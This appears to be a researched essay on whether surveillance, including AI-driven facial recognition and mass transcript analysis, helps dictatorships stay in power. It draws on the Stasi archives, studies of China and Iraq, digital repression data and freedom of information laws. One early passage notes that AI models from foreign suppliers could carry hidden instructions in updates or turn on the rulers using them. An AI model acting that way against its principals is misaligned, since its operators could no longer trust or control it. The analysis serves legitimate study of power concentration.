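Caplan considers foreign rivals the main check on a regime's hold on power. Richer, freer neighbours demoralise its elite, but if it shuts them out, it stops learning from them, falls behind, and may become weak enough to conquer. He says ordinary authoritarian governments hardly face this dilemma, because they can offer enough prosperity to let their people travel and trade. The check is therefore weakest on the kind of government best placed to build sophisticated surveillance. Nuclear weapons weaken it further by making conquest very dangerous, and a closed country with capable AI might be able to do much of the research it used to copy from abroad.

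Economic failure seems to be a weaker check on governments than people hope, since Stalin and Mao remained secure in power during famines. Hadshar thinks automation would weaken it further. If machines do the work and the fighting, workers can't put pressure on the government by striking, rebels have little force to use against it, and it loses a selfish reason to keep its people healthy and educated. This argument assumes very extensive automation, and until that happens, a bankrupt government still has to pay the people who guard it.

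Quarrels among the elite are more promising as a way to remove such a government, because someone has to hold power and several people usually want it. Members of a ruling group could still disagree about who should control even a flawless surveillance system. A single ruler could avoid this problem by trusting nobody, but he would then depend on his machines.

Dependence on AI is the least studied weakness of a government that uses it to hold power. Few governments can train a leading AI model, and fewer can make the chips. A ruler who rents foreign models can lose them when a supplier refuses, as Anthropic refused some military uses in early 2026, and updates from abroad could contain someone else's instructions. He can avoid refusals by running an open model on his own machines, but he will still need replacement chips for as long as he means to stay in power. Hadshar notes that fear of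 AI turning on them might also deter rulers from using it to seize power.

Citizens may gain little from this. A supplier that can switch off a dictator's AI police can also demand concessions for leaving them on, and the public would know even less about that deal than about the dictator.

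## Did the surveillance states of the twentieth century last longer because of surveillance?

Several twentieth-century governments watched their people closely enough for historians to check these arguments, and East Germany went furthest. Its Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff in October 1989. That was one for every 180 inhabitants, according to *Staatssicherheit* (Münkel 2015), a reader published by the BStU, the archive that took over the ministry's files. The Soviet KGB had about one for every 600. According to the BStU, the Stasi also had 189,000 informers. Staff and informers together came to about one person in 58.

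East Germany nevertheless lasted only forty years, and its rulers lost power within about two months in the autumn of 1989.

### How the Stasi grew

The Stasi, then three years old, failed its first serious test in June 1953, when it gave the party leadership no warning of an uprising. Berlin building workers went on strike over higher work quotas, and by 17 June the protest had spread across East Germany. Soviet tanks ended the uprising. The party dismissed the minister in charge of the Stasi and demanded regular secret reports on conditions in the country, the first of which dates from 7:30 pm on 17 June.

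The ministry grew almost sixfold from about 16,000 staff in 1956. It grew fastest between 1968 and 1982, when better relations with West Germany brought in visiting relatives, foreign correspondents and letters between teenagers, all of which the party saw as enemy influence. Growth nearly stopped in 1983 because the state was running out of money.

The Stasi gave dissidents less attention than its headcount implies. Its staff included passport inspectors and the shop assistants in the housing estate where the party leaders lived. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, the Stasi archive's online document collection, the Berlin department that dealt with the political opposition had 461 staff in 1989, and nearly 1,000 more did this work in the districts. Only about 4,000 informers were assigned to get close to people the Stasi regarded as enemies. Recruiters preferred convinced supporters of the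 regime, who were more reliable, and about half of the informers belonged to the ruling party, compared with 18.5 percent of adults. But people were careful about what they told known party loyalists.

In the 1970s the East German government wanted international recognition, and political trials embarrassed it. The Stasi turned to what it called "decomposition", which meant studying an opposition group for weaknesses and then quietly splitting it. Informers posed as friends, spread mistrust and arranged for people to fail in their careers. This suited a government that wanted to suppress opposition without angering the public.

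### What the leaders knew in 1989

On 1 June 1989 the Stasi reported that East Germany had 160 opposition groups with about 2,500 members, or roughly one person in 6,500. The report, translated in German History in Documents and Images as *Stasi Report on the Size and Structure of the East German Opposition*, attributes the groups to Western subversion. The Stasi thought it had them under control, and to some extent it did. An informer told it in advance that activists were about to found New Forum, which became the best-known opposition movement of that autumn. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, officers watched without intervening and did not foresee the effect the movement would have.

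The people who brought the government down mostly belonged to no group, so even a complete list of activists would have left out nearly all of them. They had kept their views to themselves, which Kuran called preference falsification, and many made up their minds only that summer, when Hungary opened its border and thousands of East Germans left through it.

On 11 September 1989 the Stasi told the party leadership that criticism was now coming from the regime's own supporters, according to the Stasi-Mediathek. Two days later it reported that people trying to emigrate thought much the same as everyone else, and that loyal citizens wanted the leadership to act as fast as possible. The Stasi-Mediathek suspects that the more intelligent Stasi officers were attributing their own opinions to other people. Stasi-Mediathek's *Hinweise auf Reaktionen progressiver Kräfte zur innenpolitischen Lage in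 der DDR* reproduces a report of 8 October in which even people close to the system doubted that Erich Honecker, the party leader, could still govern. His successor, Egon Krenz, read on 6 November that people were demanding full disclosure of the country's problems, including its finances and debts, in a report published by the Bundesarchiv, Germany's federal archive.

Honecker's circle had long preferred not to hear such things. While Poland and Hungary reformed, the party leaders believed East Germany was an island of stability, according to the Stasi-Mediathek. Erich Mielke, the minister for state security, complained to parliament on 13 November that much of what his ministry had reported "was not always taken into account". He had good reason to shift the blame, but the surviving reports largely support his claim. Honecker was not the first leader to object. In 1957 his predecessor,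 Walter Ulbricht, complained that the reports on public mood damaged the party and spread the enemy's propaganda by legal means, and the ministry then cut them back sharply for about three years.

Better-informed leaders would still have had few good options. The party told the Stasi to stop the exodus through Hungary without restricting ordinary holidays, which was impossible. The party could have used force, and police used water cannon in Dresden on 4 October and made many arrests in Berlin on the 7th. But when 70,000 people marched in Leipzig on 9 October, the authorities held back. The Stasi feared that too much violence would bring the factory workers out, as it had in 1953, and unlike then, the Soviet army stayed in its barracks. Security chiefs later discussed declaring a state of emergency, but the Politburo, the party's top committee, refused to consider it. When citizens occupied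 the Stasi's offices in December, its heavily armed staff did not resist.

### Did informers make people easier to rule?

In the model where citizens must act together, people challenge a ruler only if they expect others to join them. A government that destroys trust between neighbours should therefore be harder to overthrow. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) measures how much informers damaged trust in East Germany.

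The Stasi may have recruited more informers where it already expected trouble, so simply comparing counties with many informers and counties with few would be misleading. Lichter and colleagues instead compared neighbouring counties on either side of a district border. These were alike in most respects because East Germany ran almost everything from Berlin, but they could have very different numbers of informers because the Stasi's district offices decided for themselves how to watch their territory. To isolate the effect of the district office's habits, they predicted each county's number of informers from the rest of its district.

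The average county had 38 informers per 10,000 people, not counting those who only provided flats or telephones. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical gap between a county and the average, was 14. The researchers then followed people who had lived in these counties before the Berlin Wall fell, using a household survey that began in the East in June 1990. Fourteen more informers per 10,000 people had these effects:

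| Outcome after reunification | Effect |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | 0.1 standard deviations lower |
| Reciprocal behaviour | 0.18 standard deviations lower |
| Monthly income | 84 euros lower |
| Share of time unemployed | 1.4 percentage points higher |

The effect would move a person from the middle of the trust distribution down to about the 46th percentile. That is a modest change for one person, but it is notable that it still appeared when the survey asked about trust in 2003 and 2008, long after the informers had stopped reporting. People from heavily watched counties were also less interested in politics. The estimated effects grew as the comparison became stricter, which suggests that cruder comparisons understate the harm.

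The study provides limited evidence on whether surveillance helped the regime survive. Every East German county had informers, so the study compares more surveillance with less rather than with none. Its outcomes date from after the regime fell, so it can show that the Stasi made people warier of each other but not that this wariness kept the party in power.

Evidence from communist Poland suggests that surveillance can increase protest rather than prevent it. In "Does State Repression Spark Protests?" (2022), the political scientists Anselm Hager and Krzysztof Krakowski used formerly secret files to find out where the secret police had officers. Places with officers were more likely to see protests, though they saw less sabotage. To rule out that the police had gone where people were already restless, Hager and Krakowski looked at Catholic priests who secretly worked for the police. The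 Church moved priests between parishes for its own reasons, so whether a community got a spy priest had little to do with its politics.

Interviews and archives suggested that surveillance backfired because it made people angry and gave them a reason to show which side they were on. Any neighbour might be an informer, but most informers would avoid the risk of marching down the main street in daylight. Protesters held back from sabotage because they wanted onlookers to see that their aims were political.

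The method's weak point is its assumption that priests did not encourage or discourage protest themselves. They could have done so whatever the police did, because Polish churches were at the centre of opposition life. It's also unclear how far the finding applies to software. Poles could see or guess who the officers were, but a person who doesn't know that a computer reads his messages can't be angry about it.

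### Punishing the wrong people in Iraq

The strongest historical evidence that detailed knowledge of citizens protects a ruler comes from Saddam Hussein's Iraq. In *State of Repression* (2018), the political scientist Lisa Blaydes used the files of the ruling Ba'th Party, which were taken out of Iraq after the American invasion of 2003. The files include records on party members, schoolboys and their families, and rumours that officials overheard.

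Blaydes found that the regime knew some communities far better than others. Around Saddam's home town of Tikrit, party men knew the families and could find the individual who had caused offence. They often could not do this in much of the Shia south or in the Kurdish north, where many people spoke no Arabic and lived in mountains that officials rarely reached. There the regime punished families, villages or whole districts. The worst case was the Anfal campaign of 1988, when Iraqi forces killed at least 50,000 Kurds, according to a Human Rights Watch estimate.

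People gain little by obeying if they may be punished for what a cousin did. Blaydes argues that collective punishment united people against the government, whereas individual punishment left them isolated and outwardly loyal. When Iraq's army lost Kuwait in early 1991, uprisings spread through 14 of the country's 18 provinces, in the Kurdish north and the Shia south, while the Sunni centre around Tikrit and Baghdad stayed mostly quiet.

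Legibility explains only part of this difference, because the regime also had less to offer the communities it knew least and had excluded many of their members from power. Knowing a group well also did not make the group's leading members loyal. For example, several of the plots against Saddam in the 1990s involved Sunni officers from tribes he had relied on.

The Iraqi case is more worrying for AI than the Polish one. Saddam's officials killed and deported whole communities partly because they lacked the means to pick out individuals, and this made enemies for them. Software that reads Kurdish as easily as Arabic would have made individuals much easier to identify, which might have led to fewer deaths but made Saddam more secure.

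### Complaints and how to answer them

Communist governments also learned a great deal from people who wrote to them. In *Dictatorship and Information* (2023), the political scientist Martin Dimitrov describes how these governments combined what people volunteered in letters with information people had not meant to give, which came from secret police, party branches and confidential news bulletins. People wrote to complain about a leaking roof or a shop with no meat, and they signed their names because they wanted the problem fixed.

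Citizens' complaints ease the dictator's dilemma, since someone who wants a new flat has good reason to be truthful about the old one. They also let leaders answer private grumbling with housing, consumer goods or the dismissal of a bad manager, and keep arrests for people who organised. In earlier work on Bulgaria, Dimitrov treats a fall in complaints as a bad sign, because people stop writing when they no longer expect an answer.

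Dimitrov notes that communist regimes have lasted longer on average than other single-party regimes, and he attributes part of that to their information systems. These regimes also controlled jobs, housing and the army, so it is hard to say how much the information systems contributed. In his account, surveillance can prolong a regime by helping it govern a little better. Governing better is expensive. East Germany in the 1980s could read many letters about shortages, but it was heavily in debt and could not fill the shops.

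### Why the survivors are missing

Governments that feel threatened spy more, and this alone can make surveillance look useless. Suppose half of all dictatorships face little opposition and have a 1 percent risk of falling in any year. The other half face strong opposition and would have a 6 percent risk, but they build a large secret police that cuts it to 3 percent. The states with a large secret police would still fall three times as often as the others, even though the police had halved their risk.

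The surviving files are also a biased sample. Historians can read the Stasi's records because East Germany collapsed, while the records of North Korea's security services, which have helped to keep one family in power since the 1940s, remain closed. If surveillance works best in the states that are still standing, the open archives contain mainly its failures. The Stasi also began destroying documents in November 1989, above all those on informers and on intercepted mail and phone calls, so the record is thinner on the kind of surveillance that most resembles today's. The bias toward failures is weaker in Iraq's files than in eastern Europe's, because a foreign army removed Saddam and opened the files of a regime that had survived every threat at home.

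In eastern Europe, Soviet power is the hardest thing to separate out. The historian Jens Gieseke has compared the region's secret police in the late 1980s:

| Country | Inhabitants per full-time officer | Communist party lost control of government |
|---|---|---|
| East Germany | 180 | Late 1989 |
| Soviet Union | 600 | 1991 |
| Czechoslovakia | 870 | December 1989 |
| Romania | 1,550 | December 1989 |
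| Poland | 1,570 | August to September 1989 |

East Germany had almost nine times as many secret police officers per head as Poland, but its government outlasted Poland's by only a few months. This doesn't show that the extra officers achieved nothing, because Moscow had propped up all the eastern European regimes except Romania's, largely with the threat of its army, and in 1989 it stopped. Since one event brought down several governments at once, their falls are closer to one observation than to several.

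The Berlin Wall and the Soviet garrison probably explain more of the East German regime's long life than the Stasi's informers do. About 2.7 million people, a fifth of the population, left between 1949 and 1961, as Lichter and colleagues report. After the government built the Wall in August 1961, only about 0.1 percent emigrated each year. The country's long calm began then, several years before the Stasi's biggest expansion, and ended within months of the opening of Hungary's border. The Stasi's most likely contribution was to keep the opposition small and divided, leaving it without leaders in 1989 who could easily have taken over the government. That made the state harder to challenge in ordinary years but did not help it much once tens of thousands of people were in the streets.

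### Paper, labour and politics

AI would remove some of the Stasi's limits and leave others alone, so it matters which ones were decisive.

Labour severely limited the Stasi's surveillance. If all 91,000 staff had spent forty hours a week listening to people, they could have given each inhabitant about 13 minutes a week. In practice the Stasi tapped only the phones of chosen people or numbers. Its mail department had some 2,000 staff, who steamed open letters picked out by address, handwriting or appearance and tried to return them to the post within twelve hours. Suppose a state of the same size had transcripts of twenty hours of speech a week from every inhabitant. A year of transcripts would come to about 200 trillion tokens, which an AI model could read for roughly $20 million at the price Dwarkesh Patel used for his camera estimate. Recording and transcribing the speech would cost far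 more, but would not require large numbers of listeners.

A state that could do this would probably have seen the change of mood earlier than the Stasi did. In the spring of 1989 it might have found loyal party members telling their families that the system was finished. The leaders got such news in the September reports and did very little, which shows how they would have responded to it in the spring. Acting on it would have required either reforms that threatened their own position or money they didn't have.

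The shortage of money had also weakened repression. Between 1963 and 1989 West Germany paid for the release of more than 33,000 East German political prisoners, over a third of everyone convicted on political charges in those years. Münkel reports that East Germany used most of the income from 1974 onwards to balance its foreign payments. Some people who wanted to emigrate got themselves arrested on purpose, hoping West Germany would buy their release. Stasi officers became demoralised as they watched their prisoners leave for the West, and in the 1980s the government restrained them further because it feared for its reputation abroad. A richer dictatorship, or one less worried about its creditors' opinion, would have escaped this limit even without computers.

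The refusal to shoot protesters came partly from calculation. The Stasi expected violence to make the protests bigger, and a more accurate forecast might have confirmed that fear or removed it. Much of the refusal also came from loss of belief. By the autumn of 1989 the Stasi's leaders wanted Honecker gone, and Mielke, the minister for state security, backed his removal. Junior officers felt that their generals had abandoned them. Better monitoring of officials helps a ruler when the disloyal are few enough to replace, but in East Germany the doubters included Mielke and, very likely, the analysts who wrote his reports.

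## Has digital and AI surveillance reduced protest and kept rulers in power?

The archives open to historians mostly cover governments that fell, whereas much of the research on digital surveillance concerns China, whose government has survived. Researchers can still compare the hundreds of Chinese local governments that bought similar technology at different times.

### Police software and unrest in China

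*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines nearly three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019 with 9,267 episodes of local unrest from 2014 to 2020. The unrest data come from GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports around the world. In about 28,000 of the contracts, police or other security bodies bought from companies that make facial-recognition AI. Police in one north-eastern city ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

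Local police bought more of this software after unrest. When a prefecture (the level of government above the county) had one standard deviation more unrest in one quarter, it bought about 0.2 standard deviations more police AI in the next. Like a large secret police, the software is therefore most common where there is most unrest, so simply comparing places with more and less of it would give a misleading picture of its effect on protest.

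Beraja and colleagues got round this by using the weather, which affects whether people turn out and which no police force controls. They took 18 measurements, such as rain, thunder and visibility, and had software select the combinations that best predicted unrest in a prefecture, allowing the weather to matter more on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China. They then asked whether weather that favours unrest led to less of it where the police had already built up more AI:

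$$U_{i,t} = \beta_1 A_{i,t-1} + \beta_2 W_{i,t} + \beta_3 \,(W_{i,t} \times A_{i,t-1}) + \text{controls}$$

Here $U$ is unrest in prefecture $i$ in quarter $t$, $A$ is the stock of police AI the prefecture had bought by the previous quarter, and $W$ is the unrest predicted from the weather. All three are in standard deviations. If AI helps the police, $\beta_3$ should be negative.

| What the prefecture had bought | Effect of weather at an average stock ($\beta_2$) | Change per extra standard deviation of stock ($\beta_3$) | Reduction |
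|---|---|---|---|
| Police AI | 0.92 | −0.23 | 25% |
| Police AI together with cameras | 0.91 | −0.57 | 62% |
| AI for other bodies, such as hospitals and schools | 0.94 | −0.04 (not significant) | 5% |

Beraja and colleagues describe the combined reduction from AI and cameras as a half, which is slightly cautious. Cameras alone did not reduce unrest. This makes sense if footage is of little use until software can identify the people in it. Hospital and school AI had no effect, which suggests that the results for police AI do not simply reflect better-run local governments.

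The result for police AI alone is borderline. Beraja and colleagues estimated it four times, controlling for different local conditions each time, and two of the four estimates were significant only at the 10 percent level. The result for AI with cameras was significant at the usual 5 percent level every time.

It is also unclear whether AI lowered the total amount of unrest. $W$ is measured relative to its average, so $\beta_1$ is the association between AI and unrest in average weather. It was close to zero for police AI (−0.008) and about +0.25 for AI with cameras, meaning that better-equipped places had more unrest. Neither number measures the effect of the technology, since police buy it where they expect trouble. The study gives much better evidence that AI dampens surges in unrest than that it lowers the average.

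The unrest data have weaknesses too. Only about a quarter of the events are protests, and the rest are public demands and threats, such as a threat to boycott. The data also include only events that reached the news. Beraja and colleagues argue that Chinese censors generally tolerate reports of local unrest, and their counts resemble those of Radio Free Asia. But police who can identify a protester can probably also identify the person who sent a reporter the video, so some of the unrest that surveillance seems to have prevented may have just gone unreported. The data end before the zero-covid protests of November 2022, which broke out in cities with many cameras.

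A newer study, *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, avoids some of these problems by using far more protests: 136,330 with known locations. So far it exists only as an abstract for a conference in August 2026. Its researchers located cameras by running image-recognition software on 8.2 million street-view photographs. They distinguish the caution people feel when they can see a camera from the ability of the police to identify organisers and stop them in advance.

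Camera density had no reliable effect on the number of protests in a city. Cameras did reduce protest within 200 metres of the most heavily watched spots, but some of it seems to have moved a few streets away. Facial recognition was associated with fewer protests across whole cities, especially where cameras were densest. This agrees with *AI-tocracy*, which makes the finding more credible, though both studies use purchasing records to measure police AI. The abstract doesn't include the size of the facial recognition effect or any source of variation, such as weather, that would separate cause from effect.

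Software can now look for protests directly. Radio Free Asia's *In China, AI cameras alert police when a banner is unfurled* describes a system that the Chinese company Dahua launched in 2021. It is not known which police forces use it.

### Contracts that pay for better software

Beraja and colleagues also studied how police contracts affect the companies that win them. They looked at firms whose first government contract came from a security body in a prefecture with above-average recent unrest. Two years later, these firms had released about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 percent. Around half of the extra products were for commercial customers, such as shops. The firms were also three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting.

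To check that firms with police contracts were not just better connected, the researchers compared them with firms that won contracts from hospitals, schools and similar bodies in places with similar levels of unrest. The firms with police contracts still produced more, although the two groups had looked similar before winning them. One likely reason is that police work gives a company access to enormous numbers of face images.

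This matters for lock-in because the market could then help pay for repression. A government that fears unrest buys software, the purchase helps the industry improve, and the police can then buy a better product. Beraja and colleagues call a stable version of this cycle "AI-tocracy", but they say AI is not yet the main source of China's political stability. The number of products is also a poor measure of their quality, and they describe most of the products as small inventions.

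### More arrests and less welfare

In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2020), Xu considers a government that cannot tell committed opponents from mildly unhappy people, so it has to keep everyone content with welfare and public services, which is expensive. He argues that once better information lets the government identify the committed opponents, arresting them is cheaper, and the mildly unhappy are unlikely to organise without them.

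Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, which linked police databases across China. Hotels, internet cafés and railway stations scan people's identity cards, and the system checks them against a watchlist. A local official told Xu that when someone on the list books a train ticket and plans to take a complaint to Beijing, the system alerts their local police, who send officers to stop the journey.

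About 40 prefectures had finished the first phase by 2005. Counties in these prefectures then spent 3.6 to 11.6 percent more on police, prosecutors and courts than other counties did, depending on the estimation method. Later the government installed street cameras in 660 pilot counties, in stages up to 2012. These counties each arrested about 0.1 more political activists a year, against an average of 0.13, so political arrests almost doubled. That is roughly 60 extra arrests a year across all the pilot counties, though the database Xu used surely misses many cases.

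Welfare spending grew more slowly in the counties that finished the first phase early. Xu estimates that each spent about 31 million yuan a year less on welfare and 29 million more on security than it otherwise would have. Better information led officials in the communist governments that Dimitrov studied to fix some of what people complained about, but it seems to have given officials in Xu's counties a reason to do less of that.

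One odd piece of evidence for this trade-off is that the pilot counties produced 12 percent less cotton than other counties after the cameras went up. Xu treats farm output as a sign of how much local governments spend on agriculture. A simpler explanation for the cotton gap is that the pilot counties were urbanising faster, which might also affect his other results on public services.

Xu measured arrests and spending, so his study does not show that protest fell. The gap in arrests had closed by 2017. He suggests that the police may have run out of dissidents to arrest, which would mean that surveillance had worked, or that dissidents may have learned to hide, which would mean that it was wearing off. His data cannot show which explanation is right.

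### Digital repression in other dictatorships

China may be a poor guide to other countries. The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024) argues that China's surveillance system is strong because it combines technology with the Communist Party's organisation, and that other governments cannot get the same results by buying Chinese equipment.

Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020), in *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, compared dictatorships around the world from 2001 to 2017. They used ratings by country experts from V-Dem, a research project that measures democracy. Their index combines six practices: censoring social media, monitoring it, shutting it down, shutting down the internet, filtering it, and running state-controlled alternatives. It leaves out cameras and facial recognition, so it provides little evidence about the tools in the Chinese studies.

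In a typical year, 58 percent of these dictatorships faced at least one protest. When a government raised its digital repression by one unit, slightly more than one standard deviation, the chance of a protest the following year fell by 4 to 6 percentage points, and the number of protests fell by 6 to 10 percent. The estimates are based on changes within each dictatorship, so lasting differences between countries such as Cuba and Jordan cannot explain the result.

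Other changes that happen at the same time as new surveillance could still explain a fall in protest. Cambodia's government blocked Facebook after a fraudulent election in 2013 and set up a "Cyber War Team" to monitor the internet, and protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017. But the government also used brute force against protesters, and anger about an election tends to fade anyway.

Frantz and colleagues also found that torture and political killings increased when digital repression did. Surveillance seems more likely to help governments choose whom to hurt than to reduce their need for violence. In Egypt, for example, the authorities arrested at least 33 opposition figures after hacking dissidents' phones.

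### From fewer protests to longer rule

There is fairly good evidence that digital repression reduces protest, especially from studies of facial recognition in China, but no comparable evidence that it keeps governments in power. Those studies cannot show that it does, because they compare places under one government that has not fallen.

Frantz and colleagues tested directly whether digital repression helps dictatorships survive. Dictatorships with one unit more digital repression were about 1.3 percentage points less likely to collapse in a given year, compared with an average risk of 3.8 percent. That would be a large effect, but it was not statistically significant under other methods. When they tested whether a regime became safer after increasing its own digital repression, they found an effect close to zero.

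That is roughly what one would expect even if digital repression works against protest. Protests brought down 23 percent of the dictatorships that fell between 2001 and 2017. If digital repression makes every kind of protest rarer by 5 points out of 58, the yearly risk of collapse falls by

$$3.8\% \times 0.23 \times \frac{5}{58} \approx 0.08\%$$

With only 41 collapses to study, nobody could detect a change that small. The change is about one seventeenth of the 1.3-point gap, so most of that gap probably comes from other differences between dictatorships. The calculation assumes that digital repression prevents dangerous protests as often as harmless ones. If repression mainly stops small protests from becoming big ones, the effect on survival could be several times larger.

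### Why dictatorships seem to last longer now

Frantz and colleagues report that from 1946 to 2000 the typical dictatorship governed for about a decade, while since 2000 it has governed for almost 25 years. They suggest that digital repression has played a part, but the figures are raw averages, and there are other explanations.

If the averages count how long the governments in power had already lasted, part of the increase is automatic. Many dictatorships began when former colonies became independent around 1960, so they could be at most about ten years old in 1970. Suppose a group of dictatorships all began in 1960, each had a 4 percent risk of falling every year, and a new dictatorship immediately replaced any that fell. Their average age would rise from 8 years in 1970 to 21 years in 2010, even though their risk of falling stayed the same.

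The start dates in the paper's chart of dictatorships since 2000 point to the same conclusion. Most of the long-lived ones, including those of China, Cuba, Saudi Arabia and North Korea, began well before the internet. By my count, 18 in the chart began after 2000. Ten of these had fallen by 2017, and only one of the ten had lasted longer than five years.

Some of the improvement is probably real, since a yearly risk of 3.8 percent corresponds to an average life of about 26 years. A decline in coups explains much of it. Coups ended about a third of the dictatorships that fell between 1946 and 2000, but only 9 percent of those that fell between 2001 and 2017. Xu notes that military juntas, which are less stable than other dictatorships, have become rare over the past thirty years. The change began around the end of the Cold War, well before governments could search social media. Meanwhile,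 the share of collapses caused by protest rose from 16 to 23 percent, which counts against the idea that digital tools have made rulers safe from protest.

Some governments that relied on heavy digital repression still fell. Tunisia under Ben Ali's party, which fell in 2011, has the third-highest average score in the chart, after North Korea and Turkmenistan. Bangladesh's government cut off the internet during protests in July 2024 and fell the following month.

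### Iran

Iran has the twelfth-highest score among the 89 dictatorships in the chart, and Frantz and colleagues count protests there in every year from 2000 to 2017. After the protests of 2022, which followed the death in custody of Mahsa Amini, a young woman arrested over her headscarf, the state used more of its technology against women. In April 2023 the police announced that they would use cameras in public places to identify women without a headscarf and send them warnings by text message. They also used an app that let approved people report cars carrying unveiled women. UN investigators condemned "online, app-based repression" in March 2025, according to Global Issues' *Iran protests* (2025). Many women in Tehran went out without a headscarf anyway, since identifying people deters them less when there are too many to punish.

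New protests began in Iran on 28 December 2025 and spread to all 31 provinces. The authorities' cameras and apps did not prevent this. Sara Hossain, who chairs the UN's investigation, told the Human Rights Council in January that thousands of people had died, according to Iran International's *UN fact-finding mission urges Iran accountability for deadly crackdown*. The authorities had reportedly arrested more than 24,000 others, including children. Alhurra's *Six Months On* (Ilves, 2026) recounts that security forces did much of the killing over two days in January, and dozens of prisoners were still under sentence of death in July. By September the UN mission had concluded that the crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity, according to The National's *Iran protest crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity, UN mission says* (2026).

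The crowds in Iran that month were large enough to test soldiers' loyalty, and the government survived because enough of its troops were willing to shoot. In East Germany in October 1989, the security forces had held back. USIP's *Digital Authoritarianism and Nonviolent Action* argues that digital tools make protests less likely to persuade a regime's supporters to change sides. One way they could do this is by keeping crowds too small to test soldiers' loyalty.

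Iran is a single case, and surveillance may have mattered more there than it appears. The police could have used cameras and phone records to find some of the people they arrested, and without earlier surveillance the protesters might have had better leaders. If the Iranian state had been as well equipped as China's, it might also have caught the protests earlier. But Iran had spent years building tools for digital repression and still needed mass killing to survive, so those tools were at best a partial substitute for violence.

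From 8 January the authorities also imposed a near-total internet shutdown. This probably kept them from seeing much of what people were saying online. Everyone else lost more information, because the shutdown obscured the true scale of the violence, according to the UN mission.

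## Do freedom of information laws restrain governments, and do they survive them?

Most countries now have a freedom of information (FOI) law. The United Nations (2025) counted 139 in September 2025, up from a dozen in the early 1990s and only one, Sweden, in 1945. Iran has had an FOI law since 2009, yet its authorities shut down the internet in January 2026 while security forces killed protesters. The number of laws is therefore not a reliable measure of state transparency, which also depends on how the laws work in practice.

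### How a request works

Freedom of information laws usually let anyone request government records, and in the United States nobody has to give a reason. Agency staff find the records described in the request, read them, black out whatever the law exempts and send the rest. American federal agencies have twenty working days to answer. State deadlines vary more. In 2024 eight states required a response to most requests within three days, and twelve set no time limit, according to *Measuring Government Openness Through Freedom of Information Requests* (Fisman, Malatinszky and Yegen, 2025).

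A requester who gets a refusal or no reply can appeal to the agency and then to someone outside it, which in the United States means a judge. Kwoka (2024) argues in *An Information Commission* that American courts have given requesters so little help that agencies have few reasons to comply fully. Many other countries have an independent commission to hear appeals. Mexico's commission, INAI, could order federal bodies to disclose records, and its commissioners sat in a room built to look like a court (Kwoka 2025, *Transparency Guardians*).

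Exemptions determine how far freedom of information laws reach into the parts of the state that matter most for entrenchment. The American federal law has nine, covering such things as classified defence material, internal advice, trade secrets, personal privacy and police investigations. One lets an agency withhold whatever another statute keeps secret. *How broken is FOIA?*, from the conservative campaign group Americans for Prosperity, cites congressional auditors, who found that 91 agencies used that exemption more than 525,000 times between 2010 and 2019, under 256 different statutes. They include the National Security Agency Act of 1959, which lets the agency withhold almost anything about its activities. Agencies can also refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists, so a person who asks whether an intelligence agency holds a file on him may get the same answer either way.

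People still use these laws heavily. A TribLive commentary cites UNESCO figures of 3.5 million requests processed worldwide in 2022 and 6.7 million in 2024, although part of that rise may come from more countries reporting.

### Why rulers pass laws that constrain them

Many governments have passed FOI laws even though these laws make life harder for whoever holds office. In *The political origins of transparency*, Berliner (2014) argues that leaders who may soon be in opposition pass them to secure access to the files of whoever takes over. Berliner modelled when each country passed its law and found that passage was more likely where opposition parties posed a more credible challenge and where the top office had changed hands often in the preceding years.

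The logic fits in one line. Say a leader expects to be in office in future years with probability $p$. Secrecy is worth $S$ to him when he governs, and his rivals' secrecy costs him $L$ when they do. He gains from a law that binds both sides if

$$(1-p)\,L > p\,S, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad p < \frac{L}{L+S}$$

If a leader fears his rivals' secrecy as much as he values his own, he wants a freedom of information law when his chance of governing is below one half. If he fears their secrecy three times as much, he wants the law at any chance below three quarters. The law won't protect him if the next government can simply repeal it, so he also has reason to make it hard to undo, for instance by having an independent commission enforce it.

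Tony Blair's Labour Party, in opposition for eighteen years, promised Britain a freedom of information law and passed it in 2000. In his memoirs, written after ten years as prime minister, Blair called himself a "naive, foolish, irresponsible nincompoop" for passing it.

The pattern also holds inside Mexico. In *Competing for transparency*, Berliner and Erlich studied the 31 states and the Federal District and found that the more politically competitive ones passed access laws sooner, even after allowing for the party in power and the level of corruption. States with an entrenched dominant party passed theirs later, and OpenGlobalRights' *Open budgets, open politics?* reports that those laws were far weaker in design.

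Freedom of information laws may not prevent entrenchment. The rulers most likely to entrench themselves have the least reason to pass such a law, and a leader who inherits one and then becomes secure has a strong reason to get rid of it.

### More corruption convictions, then fewer

Most research on the laws' effects concerns corruption, and the first results looked bad. *Do Freedom of Information Laws Decrease Corruption?* (Costa, 2013) compared countries before and after adoption and found that perceived corruption rose, mostly in the early years, with no significant fall later. *Transparency pays?* (Vadlamannati and Cooray) found a similar rise in data for 132 countries from 1990 to 2011. In a 2016 Global Anticorruption Blog post, *Is Sunlight Really a Good Disinfectant?*, a writer who favours such laws called the evidence equivocal.

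But these indices measure how corrupt people believe their government is, and people learn of bribes when reporters obtain documents that used to be secret. Costa found that the rise in perceived corruption seemed to occur in countries with a free press, as one would expect if the laws were exposing corruption.

Cordis and Warren (2014), in *Sunshine as disinfectant*, tried to separate the two effects using convictions of state and local officials in the United States. CT by the Numbers' *Strong Freedom-of-Information Laws Reduce Government Corruption About 20 Percent, Study Finds* (2014) gives the period as 1986 to 2009. When a state replaced a weak law with a strong one, corruption convictions roughly doubled and then declined over time. Cordis and Warren read the jump as better detection and the decline as officials committing about 20 percent fewer corrupt acts. With invented starting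 numbers, it looks like this:

| | Corrupt acts a year | Share detected | Convictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak law | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Strong law, early years | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Strong law, later | 80 | 20% | 16 |

Corruption has fallen by a fifth, but convictions have risen by 60 percent. Anyone who compared only the first and last rows would conclude that the law had made things worse.

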